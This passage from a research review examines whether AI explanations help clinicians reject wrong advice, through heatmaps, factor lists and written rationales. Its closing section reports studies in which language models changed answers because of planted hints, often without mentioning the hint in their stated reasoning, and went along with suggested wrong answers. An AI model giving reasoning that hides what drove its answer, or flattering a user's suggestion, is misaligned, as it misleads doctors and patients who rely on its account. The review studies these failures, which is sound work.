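| Time pressure | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The last two rows also suggest a simpler explanation for the effect of time pressure. If people in a hurry give the AI more weight in every case, the slope falls whether or not they prefer advice that agrees with them. We therefore can't infer anything about confirmation bias in particular from a change in the slope. The change is also small for samples of this size, at 0.09 with a standard error of about 0.06.

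An extra analysis in the earlier paper shows the same problem. The slope was 0.52 when participants' final estimates were within five points of the truth, and 0.49 when they were off by more than 12 points. If the slope measured how much mistakes were reinforced, it should have been steeper where the mistakes were largest.

### Did pathologists give more weight to close advice?

The case for confirmation bias therefore depends on the second analysis, where the weight on the AI was 0.60 for close advice and 0.43 for distant advice. The difference is 0.17, but its standard error is about 0.18, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in the weight on participants' own estimates is 0.22, with a standard error of about 0.16. These standard errors are approximate because the same people contributed to both groups. Rosbach and colleagues tested whether each weight differed from zero,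 but not whether the weights differed between close and distant advice.

The weights for close advice are uncertain, partly because there are only 78 cases and partly because the pathologist's and the AI's estimates are close together in each one. If a pathologist says 40%, the AI says 45% and the final answer is 43%, it is hard to tell which estimate the pathologist was following.

The comparison between close and distant cases was also unfair because Rosbach and colleagues filtered the two groups differently. They kept close cases only if the AI was wrong by more than five points and all three estimates erred in the same direction. They applied neither condition to the distant cases, so the AI was sometimes right in those.

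Both analyses left out every case in which the final estimate was within five points of the truth, so they also can't show how often experts catch a mistake they share with the AI. If a pathologist and the AI had both overestimated, and the pathologist then corrected the error, the analyses would have excluded that case. They can describe how people reached wrong answers, but they can't give a rate of false confirmation.

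Even a real difference in weights would not have to be a bias. Suppose a pathologist's errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, while the AI's have a standard deviation of 5 points on half of the images and 25 on the other half. All the errors are normally distributed, and nothing on the screen shows which half an image belongs to. If the AI's estimate is 5 points from the pathologist's, the image is probably one that the AI handles well, and the best weight to give the AI is about 0.67. If its estimate is 40 points away, the image is probably one that it handles badly, and the best weight falls to about 0.37. These numbers are invented, but the real AI was also accurate on only about half of the images, so an ideal judge could have produced much the same pattern as the participants did.

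Rosbach and colleagues also used the formula introduced earlier to calculate the average weight of advice, which was 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice. Ordinary inconsistency in the pathologists' estimates could explain that gap. Suppose a pathologist estimates 40% in the first round and would estimate 50% two weeks later whatever the AI showed. If the AI's estimate is 45%, the formula gives 10/(5 + 10), or 0.67. If the AI's estimate is 80%, it gives 10/(30 + 10), or 0.25. The close advice appears to have carried more weight, even though the AI had no influence in either case. The experiment didn't include a group that repeated the task without the AI, which would have shown how much estimates drift on their own.

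Given the agreement calculation, we would expect participants to be more confident after close advice, as they were (3.87 against 3.24). Their confidence was misplaced here because Rosbach and colleagues had selected cases where the AI was wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. Showing that they were overconfident would require comparing their confidence with how often they were right across all cases with close advice. Some images may also have seemed easier from the start. Participants had also rated their confidence in the first round, so comparing ratings for the same images could have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the image.

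Everyone who used the AI also saw its explanations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanations. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the example cells may have increased people's trust in the AI and so made them more likely to follow it.

Experienced pathologists gave the AI's advice considerable weight, including when it was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research showing that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. The pathologists' average was 0.44, close to the 0.5 that would be sensible for independent advice of similar quality. Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often participants' estimates crossed a clinically important threshold, the 25% of tumour cells required for one type of DNA sequencing. With the AI's help, participants moved from the wrong side to the right side 29 times, and from the right side to the wrong side 38 times. Those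 38 cases are the opposite of what confirmation bias predicts, because the participants gave up a correct view when the AI contradicted it.

The AI's advice still reduced participants' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Participants also gave less weight to the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, which suggests that they could partly tell good advice from bad. They may therefore have weighted close and distant advice differently because the two differed in quality.

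### Psychologists, physicians and teachers

Rosbach and colleagues built on research with other professionals. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) studied psychologists who received AI recommendations on triage, or how to sort patients by the care they need. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the psychologists said they were more likely to accept a recommendation when it matched their initial decision. Those who rated their expertise more highly were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their views.

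This shows that agreement matters to psychologists, but people with relevant knowledge should find a recommendation more credible when it fits what they know. The scepticism of the self-described experts is also hard to interpret, because Bashkirova and Krpan measured how likely the psychologists said they were to accept a recommendation, not whether they were right to reject it. They compared recommendations that did and did not match, so their results cover agreement with the advice but not with the reasons behind it.

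Rosenbacke (2024) studied mistakes that physicians and an AI shared, and Rosbach and colleagues took their definition of false confirmation from his work. The physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with the AI's help. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of them changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study.

The share of errors that come from false confirmation is a poor measure of bias, because it rises as doctors get better at handling disagreement. Take 100 cases from the overlapping-errors example above, in which the doctor and the AI are both wrong in 12 cases and disagree in 16. Suppose the doctor never changes an answer that the AI confirms. If the doctor settles disagreements by tossing a coin, they get eight of those wrong, and false confirmation accounts for 12 of their 20 errors (60%). If they settle 10 of the 16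 correctly, it accounts for 12 of 18 (67%). If they settle all 16 correctly, it accounts for all 12 of their errors.

It is also unclear how often the physicians should have changed their answers. If answers that the AI agrees with are right 86% of the time, a doctor with no other evidence should keep them. The AI does harm only if it stops doctors from catching mistakes they would have caught by themselves. Measuring that harm would require a comparison group of physicians who reviewed the same cases a second time without an AI. If 10% of those physicians corrected their mistakes and almost none did after the AI agreed, the difference would be the harm from false confirmation. Rosenbacke's finding still suggests that hospitals can't count on doctors to notice errors they share with the AI.

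Rosenbacke's study mentions explainable AI in its title, but this result is based on whether the advice matched the physician's diagnosis, not on whether the explanation fitted the physician's reasoning.

Researchers have looked for the same preference outside medicine, among teachers, property professionals and civil servants. Nazaretsky and colleagues (2021) found that teachers were reluctant to accept an AI's recommendations when these contradicted what they knew or believed about their students. This finding, too, concerns recommendations rather than explanations. Teachers often know things about a student that a system does not, such as an illness or trouble at home, so some of their reluctance may have been justified. The finding does not separate justified reluctance from stubbornness.

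### Hospital admissions with and without explanations

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, varied whether people saw an explanation. They asked 23 health professionals, mostly doctors, to decide whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with both cancer and COVID-19. A tool called CORONET scored each patient from 0 to 3 for the expected severity of COVID-19 and recommended admission or discharge. For the first five patients, participants saw only the score and recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a chart that placed the patient among earlier patients and a list of factors weighted by SHAP.

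Wysocki and colleagues timed each decision and compared decisions that matched the tool's recommendation with decisions that went against it.

| Median time per decision | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Decision went against the recommendation | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

The results suggest that explanations may increase confirmation bias, because participants decided faster when the tool agreed with them and faster still when it also gave reasons. Explanations may also reduce automation bias, because participants who went against the tool took longer when they had an explanation to consider.

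Both interpretations assume that participants already had a view when they saw the recommendation, but Wysocki and colleagues do not describe recording one. A doctor whose decision matched the recommendation could have reached the same conclusion alone, or could have had no opinion and followed the tool. The first would involve confirmation bias and the second automation bias, and either could lead to a fast decision.

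The times are weak evidence about explanations. Everyone saw the cases with explanations second, so they had already practised on five patients and may also have been losing interest. The 10-second drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the 23-second rise was not (p = 0.17). Nine participants rushed through all ten patients in less than six minutes.

The tool was wrong about two patients in the experiment. CORONET considers only the severity of COVID-19, but these patients needed to be in hospital because of complications or risks from their chemotherapy. Without an explanation, 15 of the 23 participants followed the tool and discharged the first patient. With an explanation, 11 of 23 discharged the second. More people caught the error when they had an explanation, but the patients were different, and the second patient's need for admission may have been easier to see.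 On the other eight patients, participants agreed with the expert panel's decision nearly 90% of the time. Many participants evidently followed the tool when they should not have, but we don't know how many would have discharged these two patients without its advice.

In a questionnaire, Wysocki and colleagues asked participants how reassured they felt when the tool's recommendation matched their own initial decision. After seeing explanations, 22% felt more reassured than before and 35% felt less, though the overall change was not statistically significant. This result fits poorly with the idea that explanations make agreement more reassuring. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that some explanations introduced doubt because they differed from the clinician's own assessment. If so, those clinicians were comparing both the tool's answer and its reasons with their own.

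### When the reasons agree as well

A professional can agree with an AI's answer but not its reasons. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia because of a shadow at the base of the lung, and the AI also says pneumonia. If the AI's heatmap highlights a pen mark, the radiologist should give the agreement little weight. If it highlights the same shadow, and accurately shows what the AI relied on, the radiologist can at least rule out some bad reasons. But both judgments then depend on the same evidence, so if the shadow is a flaw in the image, both are wrong. Agreement from an AI that used a blood test instead would be stronger evidence, because that AI would be less likely to share the radiologist's mistake.

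When the AI gives a familiar reason, its agreement with the expert may therefore feel stronger but be less independent. None of the studies of professionals described so far in this section tested how people respond to this, because none compared familiar and unfamiliar reasons for the same advice. Wan and colleagues came closer in their job-centre experiment, but they had to infer what the counsellors believed from the counsellors' decisions.

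Wysocki and colleagues cite an experiment by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) that is more directly about explanations. Participants held their existing beliefs more strongly when an explanation supported those beliefs, but did not abandon them when an explanation contradicted them. This is better evidence of confirmation bias than a preference for agreement would be, because someone who treats a supporting explanation as evidence should do the same with a contradicting one. Rosbach and colleagues attribute a similar finding to the clinicians in Wysocki's study, who made admission decisions about cancer patients, but Wysocki and colleagues present it as Bauer's result and did not test it themselves.

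Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave the name "explanation confirmation bias" to judging an explanation by how well it matches the one expected. They admit they did this themselves while preparing their study. They thought an explanation was good when the software highlighted the words they would have picked, and were disappointed when it didn't.

Pafla and colleagues studied 136 people recruited online, not experts. Each person read short texts with questions and judged whether an AI's answers were correct. Half of the answers were correct. Some participants saw highlights generated by software, while others saw highlights that people had chosen in an earlier part of the study. All participants believed the highlights came from the AI. They rated the human highlights as better than those from one of the software methods, integrated gradients, but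 only when the AI's answer was correct. Pafla and colleagues suggest that readers share a sense of which words matter for a correct answer and prefer explanations that match it.

Participants may simply have liked highlights that took them straight to the relevant place, whether or not these matched what they expected. Another group, who saw only the AI's answer highlighted in the text, also rated this above integrated gradients when the answer was correct. Pafla and colleagues did not ask participants which words they would have chosen, so they could not test their idea directly.

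Better-liked explanations did not lead to better judgments either. People who saw human highlights judged 72% of the answers correctly, compared with 81% for integrated gradients and 79% for no highlights, though these differences were not statistically significant. Across all groups, participants accepted 48% of the AI's wrong answers. Those who trusted the AI more did worse (r = −0.38), which is unsurprising because half of its answers were wrong.

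A researcher could test experts for explanation confirmation bias by asking them to mark the signs behind their diagnosis before they see the AI's. The researcher could then check whether experts rate explanations that match their marks more highly even when the AI is wrong, and whether they accept more wrong advice as a result.

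## Do heatmaps and highlighted factors help experts reject wrong advice?

The pathology experiment could not separate the effect of the AI's explanations from the effect of its advice. To find out whether explanations make wrong advice easier or harder to reject, researchers have to give clinicians the same advice with and without an explanation. Two experiments with more than 200 clinicians each did this and found no clear benefit from heatmaps or highlighted factors. In a much smaller experiment, six radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when they had heatmaps.

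### Gains in overall accuracy

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or ways of showing the AI's uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, features such as heatmaps, similar cases and confidence scores helped users understand the system and diagnose more accurately. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led to over-reliance. These counts total 60, so at least seven studies reported both.

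Higher accuracy doesn't mean that people are good at rejecting wrong advice, as the earlier example of an expert's 100 cases showed. If the AI is right in most disagreements, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making doctors defer to the AI more often, even though they then accept more wrong advice too.

Some studies did not detect any gain in accuracy from adding explanations to AI advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI advice without explanations raised clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy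 on melanomas and on harmless lesions) from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations produced no detectable further gain (p = 0.34).

### Heatmaps that exposed a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the largest of the experiments on wrong advice in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause in each case.

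The clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI predictions, to establish how accurate they were alone. For the next six, they saw predictions, some from a reasonably accurate model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone, The Hospitalist reports.

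University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which researchers trained to predict age and then presented as predicting pneumonia. It therefore gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps faithfully highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and regions outside the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these heatmaps obvious and expected clinicians to notice the problem and stop relying on the model.

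They mostly didn't. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy figures:

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians' accuracy without any AI was 73%. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. This difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference was real, the heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient didn't have.

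This is good evidence on the effect of heatmaps because clinicians were randomly assigned to see them or not, and both groups received the same kinds of advice. The comparison with the clinicians' own accuracy is a little weaker because the patients without AI always came first. But both groups followed that order, so it can't explain why the heatmaps made so little difference.

A small benefit could still matter in practice. Suppose a hospital's model behaves like the biased AI for some patients and like the standard AI for the rest. On these figures, the model without heatmaps would do more harm than good if it was biased for over 20% of patients (2.9 / 14.2). With heatmaps, that limit would rise to about 33% (4.4 / 13.5). But the higher limit depends on differences of 1.5 and 2.2 points, and the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance.

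The participants also did not specialize in reading X-rays. Their median age was 34, and two-thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. The researchers acknowledged that other clinicians might understand the heatmaps better. The result is therefore strong evidence about the hospital clinicians who decide on treatment and weaker evidence about radiologists.

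### Boxes compared with typical examples

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other US institutions compared two kinds of AI explanation in an experiment. The 220 participants, most of them still in training, were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about six and wrong about two.

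Some participants saw "local" explanations, which were boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. Others saw "global" explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the proposed diagnosis beside the patient's. Three radiologists on the research team made both kinds by hand to imitate a good AI system.

| Accuracy | Boxes | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
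| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes' advantage with right advice was statistically significant (adjusted p < 0.001), but their small disadvantage with wrong advice was not (adjusted p = 0.39). The second comparison is imprecise because it covers only 429 diagnoses. If we treat these as independent, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 11 points in favour of the examples to 6 points in favour of the boxes.

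No group received advice without an explanation, so we can't tell from this experiment whether either kind of explanation helps doctors reject wrong advice. Participants looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice but gave a diagnosis only afterwards. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of their diagnoses were wrong, and we don't know how many of those they would have got right without the advice.

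The researchers also measured how quickly physicians agreed with the advice, which they called simple trust, by dividing agreement by time. Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the researchers warned that boxes may encourage people to rely on advice without verifying it. But a box also takes less time to read than a second X-ray. Participants spent about 20 seconds on wrong advice with boxes and 24 seconds with examples. Two physicians who were equally likely to agree could therefore get different scores because one had less to look at.

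Expertise affected the results unexpectedly. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the AI reported low confidence (65–79%), while the other doctors did so only if it reported high confidence (80–94%). The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence particularly swayed the non-radiologists, while radiologists were sceptical of typical examples shown with low confidence. In Gaube's earlier X-ray experiment, AI annotations helped non-radiologists more than radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*.

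Radiologists seemed to sense which advice was wrong. On a usefulness scale from −4 to 4, they rated right advice 1.23 points higher than wrong advice, compared with 0.39 points for the other doctors. But rating wrong advice as less useful is weaker evidence that experts can reject it than giving the correct diagnosis instead.

### Highlighted factors and drug choices

A list of factors has an apparent advantage over a heatmap in that it names what mattered. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested such lists with 220 clinicians who prescribed antidepressants. Nearly 90% were psychiatrists, and the clinicians had prescribed these drugs for a median of ten years.

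Each clinician chose a drug in 17 scenarios, which appeared in random order. Five had no AI advice, eight had good advice and four had bad advice. The advice came in four forms:

- with no explanation
- with an empty explanation, which stated only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnostic codes
- with four highlighted facts from the patient's medical history
- with prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

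Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated each option as a best (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choice. Without advice, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average.

| Average score | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Highlighted facts | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The score for bad advice with highlighted facts was significantly lower than the score with no advice at all, so the highlighting did not prevent the harm. The experiment doesn't show that highlighting made bad advice more persuasive. The relevant comparison is with bad advice that had no explanation, and those two scores differ by only 0.036, while each has a margin of error of about 0.048 either way.

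The explanations may have had little chance to help, because clinicians often ignored the AI. Their average score with advice was 0.356, almost the same as without it, while the AI alone would have scored 0.667. Even good advice did not raise their scores significantly. The screen also listed five drugs in order of preference, and only the first was a poor choice in the bad-advice scenarios, so a clinician could easily pick another.

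Highlighted facts may also be a poor way to expose this kind of mistake. In one scenario, the bad recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs. An explanation can list four accurate facts from the patient's history even when the drug is unsuitable. To spot the error, a clinician has to remember the problem with venlafaxine, and may then not need the explanation.

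In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors, with a median of 11 years' experience, to set doses of fluid and of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 cases under four conditions: no advice, the doses other doctors had given, the AI's suggested doses, and the AI's suggested doses with the factors that had most influenced them.

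Explaining the AI's advice did not detectably increase its influence on doctors' prescriptions. Compared with what doctors prescribed for the same patients without advice, unexplained AI advice moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and explained advice moved it by 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases.

Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and some commented that the factors didn't seem physiologically plausible. But doctors who found the explanations more useful did not follow the advice that came with them more closely.

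This experiment measured how explanations influence doctors, but it provides very little evidence about whether they help doctors catch errors. Nagendran and colleagues did not plant any wrong advice, and doctors don't agree on the best doses for sepsis, so nobody could say which prescriptions were right. If explanations had made doctors follow good doses more closely and bad ones less closely, the two effects could have cancelled out in the average. Like the weight of advice, the measure also ignores direction, so a doctor who moved away from the AI's dose would still appear to have been influenced by it.

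### The mammography experiment that found a benefit

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues got a very different result in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read 200 mammograms in three conditions: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus Grad-CAM heatmaps. The sessions were at least a month apart.

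AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the researchers created the wrong advice by secretly moving the AI's recommendation by one category in 30% of cases. The AI sorted mammograms into categories like those of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw the advice before deciding in half of the altered cases, and after an initial reading in the other half.

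| Altered cases in which radiologists went along with the wrong advice | AI advice alone | AI advice with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Advice shown after the radiologist's own reading | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Pesapane and colleagues call the first kind of mistake automation bias and the second anchoring. The second label is confusing because these radiologists abandoned a correct first impression, whereas people who anchor on their own answer stick with it. Both rows describe what this report calls over-reliance.

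The least experienced radiologists were the most susceptible to wrong advice. When the advice came first and had no heatmap, they followed it in 41.7% of altered cases, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. With heatmaps, the rate among the least experienced fell to 20.0%, while the most experienced still erred in about one altered case in six. The 41.7% and 30.0% rates represent 25 and 18 cases out of 60, with only two radiologists in each group, so the difference could reflect two cautious individuals as easily as experience.

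The main result is worth taking seriously because the participants were task experts doing their own job, and the drop was large whether the advice came first or second. The radiologists also didn't seem to achieve it by ignoring the AI altogether, since their accuracy on the unaltered cases was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% alone.

The order of the sessions is a problem, though. AuntMinnieEurope describes the three conditions as sequential and lists the heatmaps last. If every radiologist followed that order, they had already read the same mammograms twice, once with the AI's advice, before they saw any heatmaps. A month between sessions makes it harder to remember particular images, but it wouldn't make someone forget that the AI was often off by one category. A fourth session, or a separate group that used the AI twice without heatmaps, would have shown how much of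 the improvement came from practice.

Practice doesn't always bring a large gain. The neurosurgeons described earlier also saw the heatmaps last, and their accuracy hardly changed. But the reported result was overall accuracy, which can stay the same even if people respond differently to wrong advice.

The way the researchers altered the advice may also have made the heatmaps unusually helpful. They changed the category after the AI had produced it, so if they left the heatmap unchanged, it still reflected the AI's original assessment. A radiologist might then notice that a recommendation of "suspicious" didn't match a heatmap with no clear focus. When an AI makes a genuine mistake, the same faulty computation produces both the answer and the heatmap, so they are more likely to match.

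Radiologists sometimes differ by one category even without AI, so some of them may have chosen the altered category independently. Comparing these decisions with the same radiologists' unaided readings would show how often that happened.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following wrong advice that came first were 0.56 times as high with heatmaps as without (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). That would lower the rate from 36.1% to about 24%, a reduction of roughly a third, whereas the raw counts show a reduction of half. AuntMinnieEurope notes that the study took place at a single centre and that its AI was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be. The researchers say they have shown that over-reliance can be reduced, but they don't claim to estimate how common it is in real screening.

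### What an explanation has to do to prevent an error

An explanation prevents an error only if the clinician would otherwise have followed the wrong advice, the explanation contains a sign that the advice is wrong, and the clinician recognises that sign and acts on it. Suppose clinicians would follow 40 of 100 wrong recommendations without explanations. If half of the explanations for those 40 contain a sign of the error and clinicians act on half of those signs, the explanations prevent 10 mistakes. Explanations may also lead clinicians to accept some wrong advice they would otherwise have rejected, which reduces the benefit.

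In Jabbour's experiment, the biased models' heatmaps were supposed to reveal the error every time, but they recovered at most about a fifth of the lost accuracy, so most clinicians must have failed to recognise the sign or to act on it. In the mammography experiment, the number of mistakes with AI-first advice fell from 65 to 32. For heatmaps alone to have caused this drop, at least half of them would have had to contain a useful sign in the cases that mattered, and the radiologists would have had to act on at least half of those signs. That is hard to believe if the heatmaps only marked locations, because a radiologist can learn little from a location about whether a BI-RADS category is one step too high. The drop is much easier to explain if the heatmaps visibly conflicted with the altered categories, or if practice contributed to it.

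Heatmaps are best suited to exposing a model that relies on the wrong part of an image. They are little help when the AI and the doctor make the same mistake about a shadow, because a heatmap that marks the shadow will look reasonable to the doctor.

Missed findings are even harder for experts to catch, because a heatmap for cancer will usually show little over a tumour that the AI failed to detect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. An explanation that highlights only what the AI found would give them no reason to look again.

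### Recognising a bad heatmap

Even when a heatmap contains a sign of an error, the clinician has to know what a normal heatmap looks like to notice it. The size of Grad-CAM's grid suggests that heatmaps from a sound model can also be coarse and spread beyond the relevant area. A hospital doctor who sees a glow over the spine may think the software is imprecise, without suspecting that the model has estimated the patient's age. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

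Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, offer weaker evidence that clinicians struggle to reject wrong advice. They surveyed 33 people about eight ways of explaining an AI's diagnosis. They describe the participants as physicians, although 15% were medical students. Participants rated heatmaps 2.73 out of 5 for understandability, below the 3.24 they gave a diagnosis with no explanation. Across all methods, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses, and heatmaps led to the most wrong answers. But each method came with only one right and one wrong diagnosis, so a single difficult image could explain that result.

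Breast radiologists presumably know better than most hospital doctors what a mammogram heatmap should highlight. That could explain some of the difference between the mammography experiment and Jabbour's. It can't explain all of the difference, because a heatmap that highlights the bones should look odd to any doctor asked whether a patient has pneumonia. Jabbour's participants may have noticed this and given it little weight, or may not have studied the heatmaps at all. The accuracy figures don't show which.

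### How obvious the error is without help

Clinicians' ability to reject wrong advice also varies with the case, and it can vary much more between cases than between explanations. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, when the AI mistook a pneumonia in the right upper lung for congested blood vessels, participants still gave the correct diagnosis 53% of the time (24 of 45). When it reported a lung nodule on an X-ray that showed a rib fracture, only 14% did (8 of 58). Overall, accuracy with wrong advice differed by only 2.5 percentage points between boxes and typical examples.

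The rib fracture was hard to see, since participants identified it only 54% of the time even when the AI reported it, compared with 95% for the pneumonia. Doctors who can easily see the right diagnosis don't need a box to realize that the AI is wrong, and those who can't see it have little to check the box against. Explanations can probably help most when a doctor could find the right answer but needs a reason to look again. Jabbour's experiment and the mammography experiment may have differed in how many such cases they included.

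Physicians can sometimes make good decisions despite poor advice when the advice is simple. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians imperfect AI advice on six difficult treatment decisions (*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 2026). Those who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the AI. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose it 42.9% of the time.

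## What changes when the explanation is written reasoning or citations?

A heatmap shows a doctor where to look, but the doctor still has to decide what is there. A written rationale also provides an interpretation. For example, it might describe a hazy opacity at the base of the left lung as typical of pneumonia and add that the patient's fever fits. Each of these points supports the diagnosis, and the rationale may omit signs that count against it.

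Written reasons give an expert more to check against the scan, but they also remove a warning sign. A senior colleague may suspect that a trainee who misuses a technical term has also misread the scan. A language model can use the right terms to support a wrong diagnosis, so fluent prose is little evidence that the diagnosis is right.

### Written reasons compared with heatmaps

Kayser and colleagues compared text with heatmaps directly. In their study, 85 medical students and doctors, none of them specialist radiologists, each judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone for 20 X-rays, with a heatmap for 20, with a written rationale for 20 and with both for 20. Participants believed they were using four different AIs, although the same image network produced all the advice.

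Participants liked the written rationales best and the heatmaps least, and they guessed that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. Yet when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps. Overall, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Text seems to have made participants more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. They agreed with it 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other kinds of explanation.

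Participants seem to have read the text explanations, since they took 42.8 seconds per X-ray with them, compared with 39.6 seconds with a heatmap and 36.0 seconds with no explanation. But they took no longer over explanations that were factually wrong. When participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated less accurate heatmaps as more useful, so a poor heatmap could serve as a warning. Kayser and colleagues found no such pattern for text.

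Participants also found explanations more useful when they agreed with the AI, and the difference was larger for text than for heatmaps. Confirmation bias could explain this, but nobody recorded participants' initial answers, so they may instead have agreed because the text persuaded them.

The evidence against text explanations is weaker when they are compared with no explanation. The clearest difference in that comparison was that participants were 10.1% more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with relatively accurate text than when it came unexplained. Some of the study's differences also lost significance after Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Text and heatmaps together still improved accuracy after the correction, but only when good explanations came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice. A reader who has both can check whether the heatmap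 highlights the region the text describes.

### How often written reasoning leaves out what drove the answer

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers can ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint added, such as a note that the correct answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

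Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures and extends the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Young used 498 questions from general academic and graduate science tests, with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

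These models write a long working text before the answer the user sees. Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. A professional who reads only the answer would therefore usually miss the hint even when the working text mentioned it. Keyword counts are a rough measure, and the companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) distinguishes them from faithfulness, which it does not measure directly. Results vary even with more careful methods. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

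Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave hints to three commercial models answering 100 medical exam questions.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong answer given in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the wrong hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

Claude's greater openness did not make it better at resisting the hint. But the hint explicitly labeled a wrong option as correct, and Afolabi and colleagues concede that a model trained to follow instructions may be expected to comply. Few doctors would present a wrong answer to an AI so directly.

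A doctor might well type "I suspect appendicitis" into the question, though. If the model answers "appendicitis" because of that remark but lists the patient's fever and abdominal pain as its reasons, the doctor's own suspicion will look like an independent second opinion. False confirmation could easily arise this way, and the written reasons would hide the remark's influence. One of Young's six kinds of hint tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with an answer that someone has suggested. The models acknowledged those hints in 53.9% of cases.

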